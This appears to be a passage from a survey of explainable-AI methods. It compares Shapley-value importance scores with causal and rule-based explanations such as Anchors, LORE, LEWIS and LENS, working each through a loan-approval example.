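Fauvel and colleagues put importance scores and causal rules in different grades, but people often compute the scores by overwriting inputs and rerunning the model. Overwriting an input is an intervention on the model, so it belongs to Pearl's second level. A defender of scores can therefore argue that a score is already causal information about the model, expressed as a number instead of a rule.

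A list of scores also stays short when a model has many inputs. Suppose a model has 20 yes/no inputs and approves anyone with at least ten yeses. Writing it as if-then rules takes 184,756 rules, each naming ten inputs that must be "yes". Explaining one approval with scores takes 20 numbers. If the inputs are independent and each is "yes" for half the applicants, the scores show that every "yes" helped equally.

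### Calculating a Shapley value

The best-known scores are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. In explainable AI, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

The inputs join the team one at a time. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the inputs in the group S have this applicant's values. When input i joins the group S, it contributes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This contribution depends on which inputs joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

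φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the size of the group S, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each group of one, and 1/3 for the group of two.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) lists four properties that only the Shapley formula combines. The scores add up to the difference being explained. An input that never contributes gets zero, and two inputs that contribute equally to every group of other inputs get equal scores. The scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores.

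The approved applicant has a high income, low debt and the postcode. The approval rate starts at 40%. Entering a high income on all 1,000 forms raises it to 80%, and entering low debt as well raises it to 100%. In this order, income contributes 0.4 and debt 0.2. In the other order, debt raises the rate to 50% and income then raises it to 100%, so debt contributes 0.1 and income 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, income scores 0.45 and debt 0.15. Overwriting the postcode never changes the approval rate, so its score is 0.

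The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since n inputs form 2ⁿ groups, or over a million for 20 inputs. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. Most software therefore samples the groups. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

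### Three ways to leave an input out

The formula does not settle what happens to the inputs that have yet to join. Researchers use three main conventions, and each gives a different v(S):

- Marginal, or interventional: overwrite the entries in S on every form, leave the other entries as they are, and average the outputs. This is E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where f is the model.
- Conditional: average the outputs over only those forms that already have the values in S. This is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
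- Causal: set the features in S out in the world, let the other features respond, and average the outputs. This is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The scores above are marginal, and the causal version needs a causal model of the applicants' lives. Suppose living in the postcode raises people's incomes, so that if everyone moved there, 90% would have a high income. The model would then approve 72% of them.

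| Inputs set to this applicant's values | v(S), marginal | v(S), causal, if the postcode raises income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Income | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Debt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Postcode | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Income and debt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Income and postcode | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Debt and postcode | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The postcode's causal score is 1/3 × 0.32 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.17. Income gets about 0.26 and debt about 0.16. Before rounding, these add up to 0.6, as the marginal scores do.

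Suppose instead that only high earners can afford the postcode. Moving there would not change anyone's income, so the causal scores would equal the marginal ones, and the postcode would get 0. The conditional scores are 0.26, 0.16 and 0.17 in both cases, because the 1,000 forms are the same. They match the causal scores if the postcode raises income, but the postcode gets the same conditional score even if it does not.

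### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a person's real features from the entries that the model receives. Real incomes and postcodes may affect each other, but anyone can overwrite one entry on a form without changing the others. Because the entries cause the output, we can calculate the effect of overwriting one without any other causal knowledge. For the model's entries, then, the expression with do() reduces to the marginal average.

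One example is a model that returns its first input. A second input always has the same value as the first, and that value is 1 with probability 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the marginal scores are 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, while the conditional scores are 0.25 for each. The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to an input that the model ignores.

The original 2017 SHAP paper defined the scores conditionally and used marginal averages as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think marginal averages are the right quantity, and they warn against replacing them with better estimates of the conditional averages. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used software takes the marginal approach.

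Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives another argument against conditional scores. When two inputs are correlated, their conditional scores are the average of two sets of causal scores, one assuming the first input causes the second and the other assuming the reverse. Conditional scores therefore treat a correlation as if it were causation in both directions.

Marginal scores can depend on the model's output for impossible cases. If the inputs are age and possession of a driving licence, overwriting one at a time can produce a licensed driver under 16. No such person appears in the training data, so the model's output may be arbitrary. Rozenfeld considers this a practical difficulty rather than a flaw in the theory. That is fair if the aim is to describe the whole function, but an applicant has little use for a score that partly reflects the model's output for people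 who cannot exist.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend marginal scores for explaining a particular model and conditional scores for studying the process that produced the data. They tested each recommendation.

The first test used loans from the lending site LendingClub and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the inputs by score and set them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal scores than with conditional ones. However, the marginal score in a linear model is

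φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the input's weight and μᵢ its average. This is exactly how much the predicted log-odds of default fall when someone sets the input to its average, so the marginal ranking was bound to win.

The second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The researchers chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also give credit to genes that the lasso left out but that correlate with ones it used. This helps a biologist who is choosing genes for further experiments. But conditional scores do not identify causes, since a gene with no effect also gets credit if it correlates with an important one.

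Scores that are true to the data can also mislead people about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who ate breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose depends on the carbohydrate eaten and on whether the patient has diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

In Martin and Haufe's example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and carbohydrate has no effect on who has it. Yet higher carbohydrate intake gets a negative score, because a big breakfast is another possible explanation for a high glucose reading. At a reading of 130, their equation gives a 99% probability of diabetes after 20 grams of carbohydrate but only 21% after 60 grams. A good predictor should use this information, so the negative score describes the prediction correctly and is wrong only if read as medical advice that eating carbohydrate protects against diabetes.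 Their modified score intervenes on the other inputs instead of observing them, and gives carbohydrate no importance.

### The case for causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal scores describe the model's direct use of its inputs, but think people want more than that. If season affects temperature and temperature affects bicycle rentals, a person would naturally give season some credit, but marginal scores assign it none when the model uses only temperature.

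Heskes and colleagues tested this on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, and the temperature was about 13°C on both days. With marginal scores, the explanations for the two predictions were almost the same, based mainly on temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. With causal scores, both season and temperature received credit, and the explanations for the two days differed. Heskes and colleagues think this is closer to how people explain events, by comparing them with what is normal, but they left user studies to later work.

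The scores also depend on how we share credit between a cause and its effect. An "asymmetric" version counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects, so a root cause gets all the credit for what it does through other inputs. If the postcode raises income, the applicant's asymmetric scores are about 0.35 for the postcode, 0.09 for income and 0.16 for debt, so the postcode gets more than half the total even though the model never uses it.

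This doesn't make the marginal scores wrong, because the two versions measure different things. If a clerk edits the postcode entry, the model's output doesn't change, as the marginal score of 0 implies. The causal score of 0.17 might matter to someone deciding where to live, if the postcode really affects income as assumed. Causal scores require a causal graph, or at least a partial order of the inputs, and any mistake in it carries over to the scores.

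*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes causal Shapley values, which explain the model's prediction, from "do-Shapley" values, which explain the real outcome, such as whether the borrower repays. The paper also proposes scoring the arrows of a causal graph and adding up the scores of the arrows that leave each input.

Causal scores have come to need less computation. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) save work by skipping redundant interventions. In the loan example, setting the postcode adds nothing once income is set, so six of the eight groups are enough. For n inputs, the number of groups needed ranges from about n to 2ⁿ, depending on the graph. They also prove that if the graph and the data are enough to determine the effect of setting each input alone, they are enough for any group of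 inputs.

By 2026 researchers had not agreed on a single version of the score. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every score depends on assumptions and that researchers should state which version they computed. They cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of the disagreement over Shapley values is about which question to ask, and a user who sees only the numbers cannot tell which question they were computed to answer.

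### CXPlain and masking

Some researchers define the score itself as a causal effect. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) starts from the economist Clive Granger's definition, under which one variable causes another if leaving it out makes the other harder to predict. The definition requires that the cause come first and that the data include every relevant variable. Observational data cannot confirm these conditions, but they hold by construction in a trained model, because the inputs precede the output and a deterministic model uses nothing else.

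Schwab and Karlen mask one input at a time, for example by replacing it with its average, and measure how much the model's error rises:

Δεᵢ = error without input i − error with all inputs

They divide each rise by the total so that the scores add up to 1. They then train a second model to predict these scores from the inputs alone. Preparing the training data takes n + 1 runs of the original model per case, but explaining a new prediction is fast and doesn't require the correct answer. Training several such models on resampled data gives a margin of error for each score.

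In tests on pictures of digits and everyday objects, researchers masked the pixels that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. CXPlain did better than most of the other methods. But the test suits CXPlain rather well, because it learns from the effects of masking.

The scores depend on the value used to mask an input. For the approved loan applicant, replacing either the income or the debt entry with 0 turns the approval into a refusal, so each scores 0.5. Replacing the entry with its average and using squared error gives income 0.86 and debt 0.14. Schwab and Karlen advise using 0 only when it has no special meaning, and here it means "no". Masking one input at a time can also miss a joint effect. If an applicant has neither a high income nor low debt, masking any single entry still leaves a refusal, so every Δε is 0. Shapley values avoid this by changing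 inputs in groups.

Other causally framed scores estimate how likely an input was to be necessary or sufficient for the output.

### Why a score can be no better than a guess

Even a score based on real interventions may not reveal what will happen when someone changes an input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two common properties:

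- Complete: the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average output over some set of comparison cases.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up a network's gradients between a reference input and the actual one.

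The problem appears even in a model with one input. Suppose the input takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, and we want to explain the output at 3. Because there is only one input, a complete method must give it a score equal to the output at 3 minus the average output.

| Outputs for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average output | Score at 3 | Effect of raising the input from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
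| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 | output rises by 1 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | output falls by 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | none |

Models that behave identically near 3 can also get different scores. If the first model's output at 5 were 10 instead of 5, the average would be 4 and the score at 3 would be −1. If the output at 5 were 0, the score would be +1. In each case, raising the input from 3 to 4 would still raise the output by 1.

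Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that, for any score and any behaviour near the case in question, some model has both. This is possible because the scores depend partly on faraway comparison cases, where the model's outputs can take whatever values produce the required average.

They express the consequence as a limit on any test that uses only the score to choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising" and "falling":

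specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates on the two kinds of model, each measured on the model of that kind where the test performs worst. If the test correctly identifies every rising model at least 80% of the time, it correctly identifies some falling models no more than about 20% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the score and guessing "rising" 80% of the time.

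The theorem has two main assumptions. The comparison cases must include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the possible models must be varied enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption. The proof covers continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

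Linear models are an exception. The score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so anyone who knows that the model is linear and how far the input is from its average can work out the weight βᵢ from the score, unless the input equals its average, as it does at 3 in the table. At 5, the rising model gets a score of 2 and the falling model −2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend the point to nearly linear models, showing that, under mild conditions, scores with these properties equal the gradient times the distance from a reference point, plus a remainder whose possible size grows with the model's curvature.

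The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the case in question, reliably predicts the effects of very small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't, because their scores still depend on cases far from that one.

### Tests on eight datasets

The theorem concerns the worst case, and scores might be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wines, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 predictions per network. Then they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect on the network's output with the effect inferred from the scores.

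The two tasks were to decide whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the example being explained, such as gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

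SHAP is defined to compare a prediction with the average one, not to predict the effect of a 10% change, so a defender could call these tasks unfair. But people do use the scores to judge what effect a change would have. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

Their remedy is to decide precisely what one wants to know and then query the model directly. To learn what happens when the input rises from 3 to 4, one can run the model at 4. They also calculate how many queries are enough to detect whether a model responds to an input, if there is a known limit on how steeply its output can change. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the aim is to detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change in input. By their formula, five queries at random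 points detect it 92% of the time for a single input. For ten inputs varied together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The number of queries therefore grows quickly as the question broadens, and broad questions are where the brevity of scores was most attractive.

### Thresholds, combinations and direction

An input's score measures how much the output changes because the input has its present value instead of a typical one. That value may be unusually low, so a positive score doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the output. When the falling model's input is 1, for example, its output is 5 and the input's score is +2, yet raising the input lowers the output.

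Thresholds disappear as well. These three models all give a score of 2 when the input is 5:

| Outputs for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Score at 5 | Output if the input drops to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 5 |

Someone who wants to keep the output high needs to know the input value at which it drops. A rule such as "if the input is at least 3, the output is 5" would make that threshold explicit.

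Combinations are harder still. For the applicant with neither a high income nor low debt, the bank's model gives income and debt marginal scores of −0.2 each. Suppose a second bank's model outputs a probability of approval for the same 1,000 applicants.

| Applicant has | First bank's output | Second bank's output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High income only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Low debt only | 0 | 0.5 |
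| Both | 1 | 0.3 |

The second model also averages 0.4 and gives this applicant −0.2 for each input. The applicant needs both changes at the first bank, but at the second, a high income alone gives the best chance of approval, and adding low debt lowers it. Extensions of the Shapley value that score pairs of inputs can distinguish the two models, because the pair gets +0.4 at the first bank and −0.4 at the second. But 20 inputs form 190 pairs, and a condition may involve three or more inputs.

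Importance rankings can also change when a model with correlated inputs is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models can rely on different correlated inputs, no ranking of those inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, one loan model might rely on income, and a retrained one might rely on postcode. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and postcode first for the other. Keeping the ranking stable would require misranking the inputs for one model or leaving them unranked, which would make the ranking incomplete.

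### How much a score reveals depends on what the user already knows

Scores can be informative when the user already knows a lot about the model. Suppose a user knows the sizes of the eight groups of loan applicants, and that the model only approves or refuses, with no randomness. The rule without "only then" left 64 of the 256 such models possible, but the marginal scores of 0.45, 0.15 and 0 leave one. The scores add up to 0.6, so the model must approve this applicant and exactly 400 people overall. Only two models do that, one using income and debt and the other using the postcode and debt, and the postcode's score of 0 rules out the second. By this measure, the scores contain more information than the rule, though few people could extract it without a calculation.

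Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study this dependence in general. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other cases more than the prediction alone does. SHAP scores are informative in this sense if the model must be a decision tree of limited depth, but not if it could be any decision tree. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) adds that SHAP scores are also informative when they come with a guarantee that they stay nearly the same for similar cases.

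Günther and colleagues prove the same two results for anchors, which explain predictions with if-then rules. If the tree can be arbitrarily complex, a rule for one prediction also gives no information about the model's other predictions, so replacing scores with rules does not by itself solve the problem.

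## From patterns to causal rules: sufficient and necessary conditions

Writing a pattern as an if-then statement gives an association rule, A → B. Here A is a set of conditions on the inputs and B is the output that tends to go with them. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* lists the usual measures of such a rule:

- Coverage, P(A): the share of all cases that meet the conditions.
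- Support, P(A, B): the share of all cases that meet the conditions and get the output.
- Confidence, P(B | A) = P(A, B) / P(A): the share of the cases meeting the conditions that get the output.
- Lift, P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B)): how many times more common the output is among those cases than among all cases.

In the loan example, the model approves 40% of the applicants overall, which gives these values:

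| Rule for approval | Coverage | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 50% | 36% | 72% | 1.8 |
| High income | 50% | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Postcode and low debt | 40% | 36% | 90% | 2.25 |
| High income and low debt | 40% | 40% | 100% | 2.5 |

Anyone with the bank's records can calculate confidence and lift by counting. But "postcode and low debt" scores higher than "high income" on both, even though the model never uses the postcode.

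### How Anchors and LORE find a rule for one prediction

To explain a single prediction, a method has to choose among the many rules that fit the case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for conditions that hold the prediction in place, so that changing the other inputs almost never changes the output. They generate many altered versions of the case in which the conditions A still hold. The rule's precision is the share of these versions, z, that get the same output as the original case, x:

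precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z | A)

The altered versions come from the distribution D. A rule qualifies if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which is 95% in the paper's examples. If several rules qualify, the method picks the one with the highest coverage.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates in each round. Calculating precision exactly would take too many runs of the model, so the method estimates it from samples and draws most of them for candidates that are hard to tell apart. The method therefore guarantees only that a rule reaches the threshold with high probability.

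The approved applicant has a high income, low debt and the postcode. No single condition reaches 95% approvals, and the best, a high income, reaches only 80%. "High income and low debt" is the only pair that reaches 95%, so the method returns it.

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, use a surrogate instead. Their method, LORE, has four steps:

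1. Breed artificial cases similar to the real one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, mixes and mutates candidates. Half the cases should get the same output as the real case and half the opposite output.
2. Fit a decision tree to the model's outputs for these cases.
3. Follow the real case down the tree. The conditions along its path form the rule.
4. Find the paths to the opposite output that require the fewest changes. These give "counterfactual rules".

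LORE's example is a 22-year-old with no job and no car who asks to borrow 10,000. The rule explaining the denial is "if age is at most 25, there is no job and the amount is over 5,000, then deny". One counterfactual rule grants the loan to someone over 25 who asks for at most 5,000, and another grants it to a clerk with a car. Unlike a plain sufficient rule, LORE's explanation therefore includes changes that would lead to a different decision.

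However, both kinds of rule come from the tree, which may differ from the model. A counterfactual rule is easy to check by making the changes and running the model again.

### The case for patterns

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that rules have clear limits. A rule applies only to cases that meet its conditions, and a reader can check whether a new case does, whereas a list of weights does not show which cases it covers.

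Rules can also express combinations. For the review "This movie is not bad", a linear explanation gives the word "not" a positive weight, which is misleading for a review containing "not good". The rule "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the prediction is positive" avoids this.

A short list of conditions makes some problems easy to spot. For one model that predicts rearrest, Anchors found a rule that applied to unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

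The researchers tested rules on new cases from three datasets, with three models for each. Where a rule applied, it correctly predicted the model's output 93% to nearly 100% of the time on average. LIME's linear explanations were right 66% to 81% of the time, but this was for a simulated user who applied them to every new case, however different from the one being explained. When the researchers restricted LIME to cases where it could match the rules' precision, neither method consistently covered more cases.

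Rules with high precision tend to have low coverage. The average rule applied to between 1% and 29% of new cases, depending on the dataset and model. A well-chosen set of rules covers more, and in one experiment ten rules covered about half the cases. Predictions close to the model's decision boundary need long rules. When a model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the rule had conditions on nine of the 12 inputs.

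### One rule, two precisions

The rule "postcode and low debt" is right for 90% of the real applicants who meet its conditions. If a clerk enters those values on every applicant's form, the rule is right for only 50% of all applicants. The rule "high income and low debt" is right for 100% in both cases.

A rule's measured precision therefore depends on how we choose the values of the other inputs. Taking them from people who meet the conditions keeps every correlation in the data, while imposing the conditions on people chosen at random breaks the correlations between those conditions and the other inputs.

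The formula for precision permits both readings of D(z | A). For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the values in the rule and draw the rest of the row from real records, which is an intervention on the model's inputs. Their method would reject the postcode rule, but a version that sampled only real applicants, with a threshold of 90%, would accept it. That version also would not favor the correct rule, since both rules cover 400 people.

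Even without a clerk, the postcode rule's confidence among real applicants would fall from 90% to 50% if high and low earners became equally common in the postcode, while the income rule's would stay at 100%. In *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2019), a group that includes the creators of LORE, give a similar reason for wanting causal explanations, which they call "more informative" than statistical ones. Causal explanations would support what-if reasoning when the population changes.

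Sampling can affect rules for text in odd ways. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, built a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". Given a review with four "very"s, Anchors returned both words. With a fifth "very", it returned only "good".

The arithmetic explains why. The software they used deletes each word outside the rule with probability 1/2. If the rule is just "good", the output stays positive as long as at least one "very" survives:

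precision("good") = 1 − (1/2)^m, where m is the number of "very"s

This is 93.75% with four occurrences of "very" and 96.9% with five, so the fifth raises the shorter rule above the 95% threshold even though the classifier depends on "very" just as much as before.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Precision measures whether a set of conditions is enough for an output, but some of those conditions may have no effect. For example, adding the postcode to "high income and low debt" leaves the precision at 100%. Likewise, the rearrest rule shows that five conditions together are enough, but to find out whether race matters, we have to change race while keeping the other conditions the same.

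Pearl's theory has a separate measure for each property. Let x be a condition, x′ its absence, y an output and y′ the opposite output. The subscript in y_x marks what the output would be if someone set the condition to x:

sufficiency = P(y_x | x′, y′)

necessity = P(y′_x′ | x, y)

Sufficiency is about cases that lack both the condition and the output. It is the probability that adding the condition would produce the output. Necessity is about cases that have both, and is the probability that removing the condition would take the output away. For the loan model, we can calculate both by overwriting one entry on each relevant form:

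| Condition | Necessity for approval | Sufficiency for approval |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 400 of 400 approvals lost: 1 | 400 of 500 refusals reversed: 0.8 |
| Low debt | 400 of 400 approvals lost: 1 | 100 of 200 refusals reversed: 0.5 |
| Postcode | 0 of 360 approvals lost: 0 | 0 of 460 refusals reversed: 0 |

Sufficiency depends on the applicants as well as the model. The model treats income and debt identically, but income is more sufficient because 80% of the people with a modest income already have low debt, while only half of those with heavy debt have a high income.

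Sufficiency also varies between individuals. For a refused applicant with low debt and a modest income, a high income has a sufficiency of 1. For an applicant with neither low debt nor a high income, each condition alone has a sufficiency of 0, but the two together have a sufficiency of 1.

### LEWIS: scores for real attributes

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, turn these probabilities into an explanation system called LEWIS, after the philosopher David Lewis. In their example, an approved applicant called Irrfan has a necessity score of 53% for credit history, meaning there is a 53% probability that a worse history would have led to refusal. LEWIS also has a combined score, the probability that the decision would be positive with the condition and negative without it. In the loan model, this score is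 0.8 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for the postcode.

The postcode's score of 0 comes from changing an entry on a form. Galhotra and colleagues instead consider changes to people's real attributes, which may affect other attributes that the model uses. These scores are hard to calculate because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the change. A causal diagram showing which attributes affect which is often enough to put limits on the scores. To get exact values, they also assume monotonicity, which means that a change for the better never turns an approval into a refusal. This rules out cases like the mixed drug, which helps some patients and harms others.

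If there are no confounders, the formulas are:

necessity = [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x)

sufficiency = [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y′ | x′)

If there are known confounders, LEWIS makes the comparison among people with the same values for them and then takes a weighted average.

The postcode's necessity and sufficiency scores depend on the causal diagram. If living in the postcode raises people's incomes and never lowers them, the approval rates of 72% and 8% give it a necessity of 0.64/0.72, or 0.89, and a sufficiency of 0.64/0.92, or 0.70. If income instead determines who can afford to live there, both scores are 0.

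Without a diagram, LEWIS assumes no confounding and would report 0.89 and 0.70 in either case. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the scores then measure correlation and have a causal meaning only if the assumptions are true. They argue that other explanation methods also rely on causal assumptions, often without stating them.

The scores also depend on which two values of an input we compare. In a worked example, LiNGAM's *Causal Explanations with LEWIS*, from the documentation for a causal inference library, sorts each input into five levels and tries every pair. One input's combined score ranges from 0 to 0.69 depending on the pair. The example reports only the pair with the highest combined score, so an input can look important because of one extreme comparison.

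Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on four real datasets. For German credit records, the status of the applicant's bank account and credit history had sufficiency scores close to 1 but low necessity scores. Improving either would reverse most refusals, but a good applicant would usually still be approved if one of them got worse. An importance score would make this difference harder to see. The correct scores for real data are unknown, so the researchers could only check that the results agreed with earlier studies and common sense.

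The researchers knew the correct scores for an artificial version of the credit data, and LEWIS's estimates were close to them. When the researchers deliberately violated the monotonicity assumption, the estimates stayed within 5% of the correct scores as long as the violation was moderate. In the same data, age and sex affected the model's output only through account status and savings. LEWIS's scores included these indirect effects, while SHAP's scores for age and sex were close to 0. Scores near 0 are consistent with what SHAP measures, which is only the model's direct use of its inputs.

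### Finding every minimal condition

LEWIS mostly scores one attribute at a time. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, search for combinations, and they define the two properties differently. For a set of conditions c and an output y:

probability of sufficiency = P(y | c)

probability of necessity = P(c | y)

They compare sufficiency to a classifier's precision and necessity to its recall. In their sense, a condition is necessary if few cases have the output without it. They regard Pearl's necessity as a second kind of sufficiency because it measures whether the absence of a condition is enough to produce the opposite output.

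These formulas contain no intervention, so their results depend on the set of cases we apply them to. Watson and colleagues call this set the context and let the user choose it. Among the bank's real applicants, 360 of the 400 approved people have the postcode, so the postcode's probability of necessity is 0.9. It is 0 by Pearl's definition. If we assigned postcodes on the forms by coin flip, Watson and colleagues' measure would fall to 0.5, the share of all applicants who would then have the postcode. The choice of context lets their framework include logical, statistical and causal explanations as special cases, but a user who wants a causal rule and chooses the wrong context will get a pattern instead.

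Their algorithm, LENS, works as follows:

1. List the candidate sets of conditions in order of preference, usually with smaller sets first.
2. Estimate each set's probability of sufficiency by pasting its values into other cases and running the model.
3. Keep a set if it reaches the threshold, and skip any larger set that contains it.
4. Report what share of the cases with this output the surviving sets cover between them.

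For the approved loan applicant, a threshold of 0.9 leaves only "high income and low debt". With a threshold of 0.75, "high income" qualifies by itself with a value of 0.8, and LENS drops the pair because it is no longer minimal.

Watson and colleagues prove that LENS finds all the minimal sets and no others if the probabilities are exact. They also show that v(S) in the Shapley formula, the approval rate for the loan model, is a probability of sufficiency. A Shapley value therefore averages how much an input adds to the sufficiency of different groups, while LENS lists the groups that are sufficient.

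In tests on German credit records and spam emails, the best set of inputs LENS found at each size was more sufficient than the same number of SHAP's top-ranked inputs. This is expected, since LENS selects sets by their sufficiency.

The comparison with Anchors is more informative because both methods are designed to meet a precision threshold. On 100 credit cases with a threshold of 0.9, Anchors missed it 14 times and LENS never did. But Anchors was set to allow misses up to 10% of the time, and 14 misses in 100 could easily be chance at that rate.

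The choice of context can greatly change which words explain a prediction. For example, a model that classifies film reviews correctly labeled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Anchors, which replaces words at random, returned a rule with six of the seven words. LENS replaced words with a fixed placeholder and found that either "choose" or "even" alone was sufficient for the negative prediction. For another review, the placeholder had to be changed to the word "plate" because the model classified the usual one as positive.

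Checking every combination is practical only for a small number of inputs. For the emails, Watson and colleagues grouped the text into about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

### Rules that hold for every input

A minimal sufficient reason is a set of the case's own input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that stops doing so if we remove any value from it. For the approved applicant, the only such reason is "high income and low debt". A refused applicant with modest income and heavy debt has two such reasons, because either value alone guarantees refusal.

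This removes the dependence on sampling. If a rule holds for every possible input, its precision is 100% in any population. But a rule that holds on 10,000 sampled cases may still fail on a rare combination of feature values that was not in the sample.

The guarantee has two drawbacks. It covers impossible inputs, such as a licensed driver under 16, so a rule may need extra conditions for cases that will never arise. A single prediction may also have many minimal sufficient reasons. In the model with 20 yes/no inputs that approves anyone with at least ten yeses, an applicant with 12 yeses has 66 such reasons, each containing ten inputs.

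Galhotra and colleagues note that these reasons correspond to sets with a sufficiency score of 1. They object that methods for finding them ignore causal links between attributes, can't handle models with randomness, and take too much computation for black-box models.

### Two causes that are each enough alone

The applicant's modest income and heavy debt are each enough to guarantee a refusal, so changing only one of them does not change the output. Neither would therefore count as a cause under the simple test of whether the output would have been different without the condition.

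Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" to deal with such cases. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, set out a later version of it. A set of conditions X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- X and the outcome both occurred;
- changing X, while holding some other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome;
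- no smaller part of X meets the previous requirement.

For this applicant, the cause is the pair "modest income and heavy debt". Changing both leads to approval, but changing only one does not. Each condition is part of the cause, and Halpern calls each such part a cause. The postcode is not part of the cause, because changing income and debt is enough for approval.

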